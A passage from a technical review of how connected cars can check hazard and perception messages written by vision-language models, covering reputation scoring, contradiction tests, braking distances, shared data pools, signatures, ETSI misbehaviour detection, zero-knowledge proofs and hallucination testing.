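If the receiving car can't see the place a message describes, another vehicle might. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a system that rates each sender by how well its reports agree with other vehicles' reports over time. Older methods keep one overall rating per sender, so a vehicle that reports twenty parked cars correctly can remain trusted while it reports one object that doesn't exist. SABER also keeps a separate record for each suspicious object, and the worst of these records limits the sender's overall rating.

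SABER calculates *q*, the probability that an object exists according to everyone except the sender under assessment. It then decides how much weight to give to the sender's agreement or disagreement:

weight = *λ* × |2*q* − 1|

where *λ* is a fixed multiplier. If other vehicles are 90 per cent sure that the object exists, the weight is 0.8*λ*. If no other vehicle has a view of the place, *q* stays at 0.5 and the weight is zero, so the report does the sender neither harm nor good. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SABER can't assess an object that no honest vehicle can see, and that one witness against another can remain undecided.

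They tested SABER on simulated scenes with three to five vehicles that exchanged lists of objects, not text. One vehicle either invented or left out a single object for ten frames in a row:

| Method and false report | False senders flagged, % | Honest vehicles flagged, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SABER, invented object | 100 | 5.6 |
| SABER, omitted object | 90.3 | 3.5 |
| Older method (MATE), invented object | 11.4 | 10.1 |
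| Older method (MATE), omitted object | 97.2 | 14.5 |

Before any false reports began, the older method had already flagged about 22 per cent of vehicles, while SABER flagged at most 1.5 per cent. SABER has fewer false alarms partly because it concentrates on nearby objects and persistent disagreements, and most honest errors in these scenes were brief and more than 50 metres away.

A VLM can make the same unintentional mistake about a scene every time, and SABER would treat that like a deliberate falsehood. This would help the receiver, since the reported object is false either way. But SABER needs several reports before it can react, and it may miss errors that last only one or two frames. A VLM that takes 1.3 seconds per message would need 13 seconds to send ten, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 180 metres in that time.

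How many cars can confirm a message depends on how many are connected. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, simulated a motorway with half of the vehicles connected and found that, on average, about 3.4 connected vehicles detected the same object. If that number falls in proportion to the share of connected vehicles, it would be about 0.7 with one vehicle in ten connected. The cars' reports would also have to be independent, and models that use similar images often make the same mistakes.

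Additional reports can even lead the receiving car to register vehicles that don't exist. In one simulation, sharing error-free data let the receiver correctly locate about 98 per cent of the surrounding vehicles. With large sensing errors, the share fell to around 75 per cent at short distances, partly because the software sometimes failed to recognise that several reports concerned the same vehicle and created a "ghost" vehicle. The position errors in that simulation had a standard deviation of about 2.5 metres at a distance of 50 metres. The trained VLM in D2-V2X was off by about 9 metres on average, so a receiver could easily mistake two such descriptions of one cyclist for two cyclists.

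### Testing descriptions for contradictions

Language models trained to compare sentences can also look for conflicts between descriptions. Yu, in *Consensus Generation of Multi-Vehicle Accident Reports Based on Vision-Language Models* (2026), uses this to combine accounts of an accident. A VLM describes the images from each vehicle's cameras. A smaller model then estimates whether one description implies another, contradicts it or does neither:

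consistency = probability of implication − probability of contradiction

The system drops descriptions whose consistency is below a threshold (Yu gives 0.3 as an example). This step compares only cameras on the same vehicle. A neural network then assigns each vehicle a weight, and the final report leaves out vehicles with low credibility.

The threshold causes a problem for hidden objects. Suppose the front camera's description says "A cyclist is crossing" and the rear camera's says "Three cars are waiting". Neither implies or contradicts the other, so their consistency is about zero. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would treat the description of the cyclist as unreliable, even though the two descriptions differ only because the cameras face opposite directions. For traffic messages, dropping only descriptions that clearly contradict better evidence would be safer.

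The experimental evidence is also weak. The full system judged the severity of simulated accidents correctly in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for a single camera. The contradiction test accounted for 2 of those 10 points. The published F1 scores, averaged over three severity levels, are 0.222 for the single camera and 0.25 for the full system. A system that gave every accident the same severity would get exactly these scores if it was right 50 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively. If that happened, neither version could tell the levels apart, and the two were scored on different sets of accidents. The full system took 10.2 seconds per scene, which may be acceptable for an accident report but not for a warning to a moving car.

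### A phantom or a real cyclist

When the receiving car doesn't have enough evidence to check a message, it still has to choose how to drive. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) describes this dilemma at a junction with a blocked view. A car may stop unnecessarily or get stuck if it treats every hidden area as occupied, but it risks hitting road users it can't see if it ignores them.

A car that ignores a real cyclist can kill somebody. Responding to a hazard that doesn't exist usually only delays the car, but hard braking can also cause a crash. Suppose a car at 50 kilometres an hour brakes at 6 metres per second squared for a nonexistent hazard, with a lorry 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the lorry hits the car at about 38 kilometres an hour.

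Slowing down gently avoids most of this danger. If the car slows to 30 kilometres an hour at 1.5 metres per second squared, and the lorry does the same 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by about 8 metres and they don't crash. At 30 kilometres an hour, the car can stop within 14 metres if the cyclist is real, compared with 30 metres at its original speed. If there is no cyclist, the car is delayed by a few seconds.

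This response needs an early warning. Slowing gently to 30 takes about 41 metres, and the car needs about 55 metres in total to stop in time. Suppose the message arrives when the reported cyclist is 70 metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed while Gemini 2.5 Flash checks the message, it has about 60 metres left. If it waits for Claude Sonnet 4 instead, it has 27 metres left, which is too short to stop even with hard braking. The car should therefore start slowing as soon as the message arrives and check it at the same time.

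*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies a similar idea without messages. A simulated car approaches the crest of a hill that may hide a stationary vehicle. One version of its planning software slows the car before the crest so that its emergency-braking system doesn't have to activate. A car that always drives this way depends less on messages, although it loses time wherever the view is poor.

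The same reasoning suggests that a receiving car should treat reports of danger differently from reports of safety. Slowing down for a cyclist reported behind the van does little harm if the report is false, but a car that speeds up because a message reports nobody there could hit a cyclist the sender's VLM missed. I would let an unconfirmed message make a car more cautious but never less. This gives up some of the promised gains in traffic flow, and frequent false alarms would still slow traffic down.

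### Keeping a report as a possibility

To respond gradually, the receiver needs a way to represent a cyclist who may or may not exist. When only another vehicle has seen an object, *G-MARK* (Gupta, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) keeps it as an uncertain candidate. Each object has a record of who reported it, which vehicles could see it, how uncertain it is and whether the reports disagree. Different parts of the driving software can then use the same candidate differently, for example by slowing down for it without planning an emergency stop.

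Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions about real recordings of two connected vehicles. The system scored 0.494 out of 1 for finding hidden objects, with answers required to be within half a metre. When they removed the other vehicle's reports, the score fell to zero, which confirms that a receiver would lose all of this benefit if it rejected everything it couldn't see. When they removed only the record of who had reported what, the score fell to 0.396 and the error in the chosen speed and steering doubled. So knowing the source of a report is useful even if the receiver can't check the report itself.

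G-MARK works from detected objects and not from sentences. This makes it fast, at 10 to 33 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but the time excludes the detection itself. It also has a weakness in common with UNCAP, because its combined confidence can only rise as more reports come in:

combined confidence = 1 − (1 − first confidence) × (1 − second confidence)

Two reports at 0.7 combine to give 0.91, even if both vehicles have mistaken the same shadow for a cyclist. Gupta and colleagues call this figure a summary, not a calibrated probability. The separate record of disagreement could warn the receiver if another vehicle had a clear view and saw nobody.

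### Looking it up in a shared pool

A fixed roadside camera can see behind the van when no other vehicle is around. *V2X-UniPool* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) stores data from such sensors in a database that cars can search. One part holds features that rarely change, such as lanes and signs. Another holds the positions and speeds of road users and the state of the traffic lights, updated ten times a second. The rest covers slower changes, such as traffic density and roadworks, updated about once a second. A car sends a request based on what it sees and plans to do, and its model receives the matching records along with the car's camera image. Each reply is only about 2.7 kilobytes.

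The researchers tested this on more than 10,000 real driving scenarios from China's DAIR-V2X-Seq recordings. They measured how far each model's planned path was from the one the human driver took:

| Model in the car | Path error after 4.5 s without the pool, m | With the pool, m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.75 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.11 | 3.10 |

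The pool clearly helped Qwen-3-8B and made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 Mini. Luo and colleagues present it as a way to reduce hallucinations, but they didn't count hallucinations. They also didn't test records from the wrong place or time, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the records' content. SafeCoop's result with meaningless text makes that comparison worth running.

A receiver could use the pool to check messages that its own cameras can't confirm. If a message reports a cyclist behind a van, the receiver could look up whether a roadside laser scanner detected anything there at that moment. The records would have to be recent, since a cyclist at 5 metres a second moves half a metre between updates in the fast part of the database and 5 metres between updates in the slow part.

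The pool can also contain false statements, because GPT-4o writes some of its entries from roadside images. If it invents a cyclist at a junction, the false entry could reach every car that asks about that junction. The receiving car would do better to check messages against entries from laser scanners or conventional detectors. It would also need to know whether the message and the entry came from the same camera image, because a match would prove little if they did.

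## What do digital signatures, message standards and safety qualification add?

A car can put a valid digital signature on a report of a cyclist that its VLM invented. To sign a message, the car's software combines it with a private key that only the sender holds. The receiver checks the result with a matching public key, which comes in a certificate from an authority that vouches for the sender. The check fails if anyone has altered the message or signed it with another key. This stops an outsider without a certificate from posing as a connected car, but it doesn't test whether the message is true.

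Cars use temporary certificates so that nobody can track them by their messages. A valid signature therefore shows that a certified station sent the message and had permission to send that type, but not which car it was. Under ETSI's 2024 standard for hazard warnings, a roadside unit can broadcast an event supplied by a traffic management centre. The unit's signature doesn't show whether a person, a conventional detector or a VLM identified the hazard.

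### Quality fields that the sender fills in

European messages have fields for the sender to state how good its information is. A hazard warning has a single InformationQuality value for the whole event, as defined in the ETSI (2018) data dictionary. The dictionary also has a confidence field for a vehicle's heading. A Collective Perception Message can give a confidence for each object's class.

These fields are most useful when the sender can measure its own error, as a satellite receiver does when it estimates how accurate its position is. Ostendorf and colleagues trained a detector on noisy positions, and it gave each reported object less weight as the object's stated position error grew. The detector had only the typical size of the error, not the actual error in each report, but that typical size was correct because the researchers had added the noise themselves. A VLM has no comparable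 way to measure its error, and the confidence figures that small models give often barely change when the image gets worse.

A high InformationQuality value from a VLM could do harm if receivers rely on it. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) describes a published method, T-VNets, that uses the field to decide how far to trust a reported event:

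trust in the event = *ρ* × average stated quality + (1 − *ρ*) × trust in the sender

The weight *ρ* lies between 0.7 and 1, so an event's trust depends mostly on what senders state about the quality of their own information. Suppose *ρ* is 0.8 and quality runs from 0 to 1. If a sender with the starting trust of 0.5 reports an imaginary crash with quality 1, the event's trust is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Even if earlier false reports had cut the sender's trust to 0.1, the event's trust would still be 0.82. It would be safer to base the quality value on the sender's record, such as the share of its past warnings that proved true.

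### Detecting and reporting a misbehaving car

ETSI defines misbehaviour as sending false or misleading information, "either purposefully or unintendedly". An honest car with a hallucinating model therefore counts as misbehaving. The standard assumes that senders check their own messages first. Receivers can then run five classes of detector, for which it gives examples:

| What the receiver compares a hazard warning with | Example of a suspicious warning | VLM error it might catch |
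| --- | --- | --- |
| The warning's own values | It has already expired | A warning written too slowly |
| The sender's earlier warnings | A field that should stay fixed has changed | An answer that varies between attempts |
| Maps, traffic data and statistics | A traffic jam is unlikely at that time | An invented jam on a quiet road |
| The receiver's own sensors | Nearby traffic is flowing too freely | An invented jam within view |
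| Other messages | Cars just behind the sender are doing over 30 km/h | An invented jam with connected cars nearby |

The first two classes can't catch a plausible mistake that the model repeats. The third can also raise suspicion about true warnings. For example, a jam at three in the morning is unusual but possible, and drivers most need warnings about unusual jams. The last two could catch a hallucination if the receiver or another connected vehicle has evidence about the relevant location.

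One of the examples is particularly relevant to VLM errors. The receiver should be suspicious if a car reports a sudden drop in traffic speed, but its next routine message gives its own speed as more than 30 kilometres an hour and its hazard lights are off. This check would catch a car whose model invented a jam while the car drove on normally. It would not catch an invented cyclist, because a car can pass a cyclist at 50 kilometres an hour without contradicting its own report.

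The position checks are too coarse to catch most VLM errors. A warning about a stationary vehicle counts as suspicious if the reported position is more than 100 metres from the sender. For an end-of-queue warning, the limit is 1 kilometre. An error of 9 metres, the average for the trained D2-V2X model, would pass either check.

Most of these detectors also need numbers or codes. The interoperability tests that ETSI (2023) published for misbehaviour detectors cover only a vehicle's messages about itself, and check its speed, position, acceleration, message timing and security data. Another language model would first have to turn a paragraph of text like LangCoop's into fields, and that model could also make mistakes. The 2026 standard has specific report structures for hazard warnings and for vehicles' messages about themselves, but none specific to the Collective Perception Message, the natural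 place for a report of a single cyclist.

A car that detects a suspicious message can report it, with the evidence, to a central Misbehaviour Authority, which may revoke the sender's certificate. This is too slow to protect the receiving car, because the car sends the report when it has a connection, perhaps over the owner's home Wi-Fi or during a garage visit, and does not wait for a reply. The standard does not specify how the car should react in the meantime.

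Revocation is also a poor remedy for hallucination. It would stop the car's true messages as well as its false ones, and every other car with the same model would keep sending messages. It may be more useful for the car maker to receive its fleet's reports first and use them for diagnostics, an option ETSI mentions only as an example. If the reports showed that a model kept hallucinating cyclists near certain road signs, the maker could retrain it, but would probably also need the sender's original image, which the report doesn't contain.

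Other cars can also end a false hazard warning by sending a negation. Under the 2024 ETSI standard, a car may do this if it has received the warning, passes through the area while the warning is still valid, and detects that the event is over. Receivers may disregard the original warning once they have verified that the negation is trustworthy. This could clear a warning about an imaginary crash, although the first cars would already have slowed down for it. But a passing car's VLM could also overlook a real obstacle and cancel a true warning. Since VLMs overlook objects so often, I would not let one send a negation without confirmation from another sensor.

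### Fresh but wrong

Receivers can reject messages that are too old, but a false message can be brand new. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LAST-V2X*, tested what happens when such a message reaches a car. They planted faults in structured messages in the CARLA simulator and ran six safety functions, including warnings about red lights and crossing traffic. Each function had a limit on the age of the information it used:

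age = current time − timestamp in the message

The age limits were 0.3 or 0.5 seconds for messages about other vehicles and 1 second for traffic lights. If a message is delayed or lost, the information soon exceeds the limit, and the car can fall back on a cautious response. A false message with a new timestamp passes the age check. If the other vehicle has no transmitter, no message arrives and the receiver has nothing to check. A VLM's omission has a similar effect.

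To find out whether a message had caused a failure, the researchers also ran each scenario with a simulated twin of the car, which had the true information instead. They counted a failure only if the car that received the messages broke the safety rule and its twin did not. In one example, the traffic-light message was stuck on green after the light had turned red. The car drove through the red light, and its twin stopped.

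Only 7 of the 50 scenarios with planted faults produced such a failure at first. Most lost or delayed messages did no harm because the functions detected or tolerated them. Wrong information that looked valid was more likely to change how the car drove. Wu and colleagues then used an automatic search and a language model to change details such as the timing of the fault or the speed of the vehicles, which raised the number to 32. A fault that seems harmless in one test may therefore cause a failure if it occurs a few seconds earlier or later. These results don't show how often failures would happen on the road, because the researchers were looking for them.

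A separate test illustrates what can happen when a warning is omitted. The first car in a line braked hard, out of the third car's view, and the second car could pass on a warning. The third car hit the second in seven of ten runs without the warning, and there were no collisions in ten runs with it.

None of the false content came from a VLM. The safety functions were also simpler than those in real cars, and most of the search for failures used a simplified simulator. But the age limits raise a practical problem for VLM messages. If the sender stamped a message with the time of the camera image, a receiver with a 0.5-second limit would reject even the fastest language message in the LACO experiments. If the sender stamped it with the time of transmission, the message would look fresh even though the cyclist had moved. European hazard warnings avoid this ambiguity by carrying both the detection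 time and the time the software generated the message, and text packets should too.

### A proof that the message follows the rules

Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026), in *Hermes' Seal*, propose that cars attach a second kind of cryptographic evidence to their messages. A zero-knowledge proof lets a sender show that some hidden numbers satisfy a rule without revealing the numbers. A car could prove, for example, that its detector was at least 75 per cent confident, without disclosing the exact confidence or the camera image. The system has four steps:

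1. An authority, such as a road-safety regulator, sets the rule and turns it into a fixed set of equations.
2. From the equations, it generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. It must then delete the secret values it used, because anyone who had them could forge proofs.
3. The car enters its private data, such as its speed and the detector's confidence, along with the public data in the message. It calculates the proof, signs the package and broadcasts it.
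4. The receiver checks the signature and the proof. If both are valid, it uses the information to plan its path. Otherwise it discards the message.

The proof is about 128 bytes long. In a test with a rule about stop signs, a consumer graphics card took 8 milliseconds to produce a proof and 1 millisecond to check one. An ordinary processor with optimised software took 18 milliseconds to produce one and 3 to check it. These times are negligible compared with the second or more that a VLM needs to write a message.

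The proof needs so few computing resources because it covers only a few comparisons at the end of the process. Hasan and colleagues cite an earlier system that proved the whole calculation of an older image-recognition network. Each proof took 20 to 30 seconds and occupied 200 to 300 kilobytes.

The proof therefore verifies how the data was processed, but not whether the result matches the scene. If a model gives an imaginary cyclist a confidence of 0.9, the car can truthfully prove that the confidence was above 0.75. The receiver would then treat the cyclist as confirmed, which could be worse than having no proof. The researchers acknowledge that the system also doesn't prove that the model ran on real sensor data, and they suggest secure hardware as a future solution. Secure hardware would make cheating harder, but a hallucination from a real image would still pass, because the model really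 did produce it.

The stop-sign rule also shows how a proof can hide an omission. At 30 miles an hour, a car needs 25.6 metres to stop by the paper's formula, which allows 13.4 metres for a one-second reaction and 12.2 for braking. The published equations give "safe" if the car is at least that far from the sign, or if its confidence in the sign is below a threshold. Suppose the car is 10 metres away and its model gives a real stop sign a confidence of only 0.5, below the threshold. The car can produce a valid proof that it is safe. The paper's separate description of the rule would give "unsafe" here, so the equations may contain a mistake. But receivers would have no reason to doubt the proof, since it would correctly follow the equations they had agreed to use.

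A second use of the system comes closer to testing accuracy. The authority sends the car a set of labelled images, and the car proves that its model found enough of the objects, without revealing the model's answers. In the published example, the model found 15 of 20 objects in five images and reported one that wasn't there. It failed the test because it missed one of the five objects marked as critical to safety. Regular tests could expose a VLM that overlooks cyclists. However, the car needs the correct answers to calculate the proof, so a car rigged to cheat could submit them as its model's output. Without cheating, a pass would show that the model did well enough on those images, but not whether its latest message was true.

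### Testing the model before it goes on the road

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (September 2026) proposes a similar test for engineers to run before they put a model in a car. The test counts three kinds of hallucination: fabrications, omissions and wrong numbers of objects. The researchers gave three models 1,000 front-camera images, all taken in Boston in daytime. Each model had to list the cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians and traffic lights it could see. Two people labelled the images by the same rules, and software compared the models' lists with those labels.

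For each image, the researchers calculated

hallucination rate = (invented objects + overlooked objects) / all objects in either list

and then averaged the rates:

| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images with a completely correct list, % | 7.8 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| Average hallucination rate, % | 73.3 | 50.8 | 41.0 |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Overlooked objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

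All three models missed more objects than they invented, and GPT-4o missed nearly 14 for each one it invented. GPT-4.5-preview missed fewer than GPT-4o but invented more. A maker that chose a model by its average error rate would therefore get one that misses fewer objects but invents more. Separate limits for missed and invented objects would be better for V2X.

The figures probably overstate how often a warning would be wrong. Listing five parked cars instead of six counts as an error, though the difference would hardly matter to another driver. The rules also excluded people on the pavement, so a model that listed a real pedestrian there would be marked as having invented one. Calling a truck a car counts as two errors, an invented car and an overlooked truck. But the test ignored distance, direction and motion, so a message could still put a correctly listed cyclist in the wrong place.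 All three models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

The researchers also tried a self-check like the one in BetterCheck on LLaVA's lists, with GPT-4o as the judge. It accepted only 62 of the 1,000 lists, 57 of them correct, and rejected 633 other correct lists, or 92 per cent of all the correct ones. That makes 690 correct lists, compared with 78 in the main test, so this part evidently used a looser standard, perhaps one that ignored omissions. The rejection of so many correct lists supports the researchers' case for testing models before use instead of relying on checks in the moving car.

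The method doesn't include an acceptable hallucination rate, so it can be used to rank models but not yet to pass or fail them. A pass mark would have to depend on what the receiving car does with the message. A rate tolerable for a note on a driver's display could be far too high for automatic braking.

Road-vehicle safety standards offer a framework for setting such limits. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. A VLM that mistakes a shadow for a cyclist falls under ISO 21448, since nothing in it has broken. Developers who follow that standard are expected to look for the conditions that trigger such failures. The Boston images could provide only a small part of the evidence needed, because they include no night scenes or bad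 weather.

The researchers argue that ISO 26262 and the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448 give too little concrete guidance on testing systems with VLMs. They rely partly on a 2018 analysis. They don't discuss ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, so their criticism may not apply to it.

A car maker can qualify the VLM in its own cars, but those cars would also receive V2X messages from other makers' models. To judge such a message, the maker would need to know which model wrote it, how that model did in tests, and whether the tests covered similar scenes. Certificates could in principle be limited to senders whose models had passed a common test. A valid signature would then be some evidence that the message is accurate.

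The researchers also write that a VLM used as a safety component would have to meet the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. In the Act as adopted in 2024, however, most of these duties do not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval, and the EU is supposed to take them into account in later vehicle rules. The Act does list safety components for managing road traffic as high-risk, so it could affect a roadside unit that writes hazard warnings more directly than a car that sends the same message.
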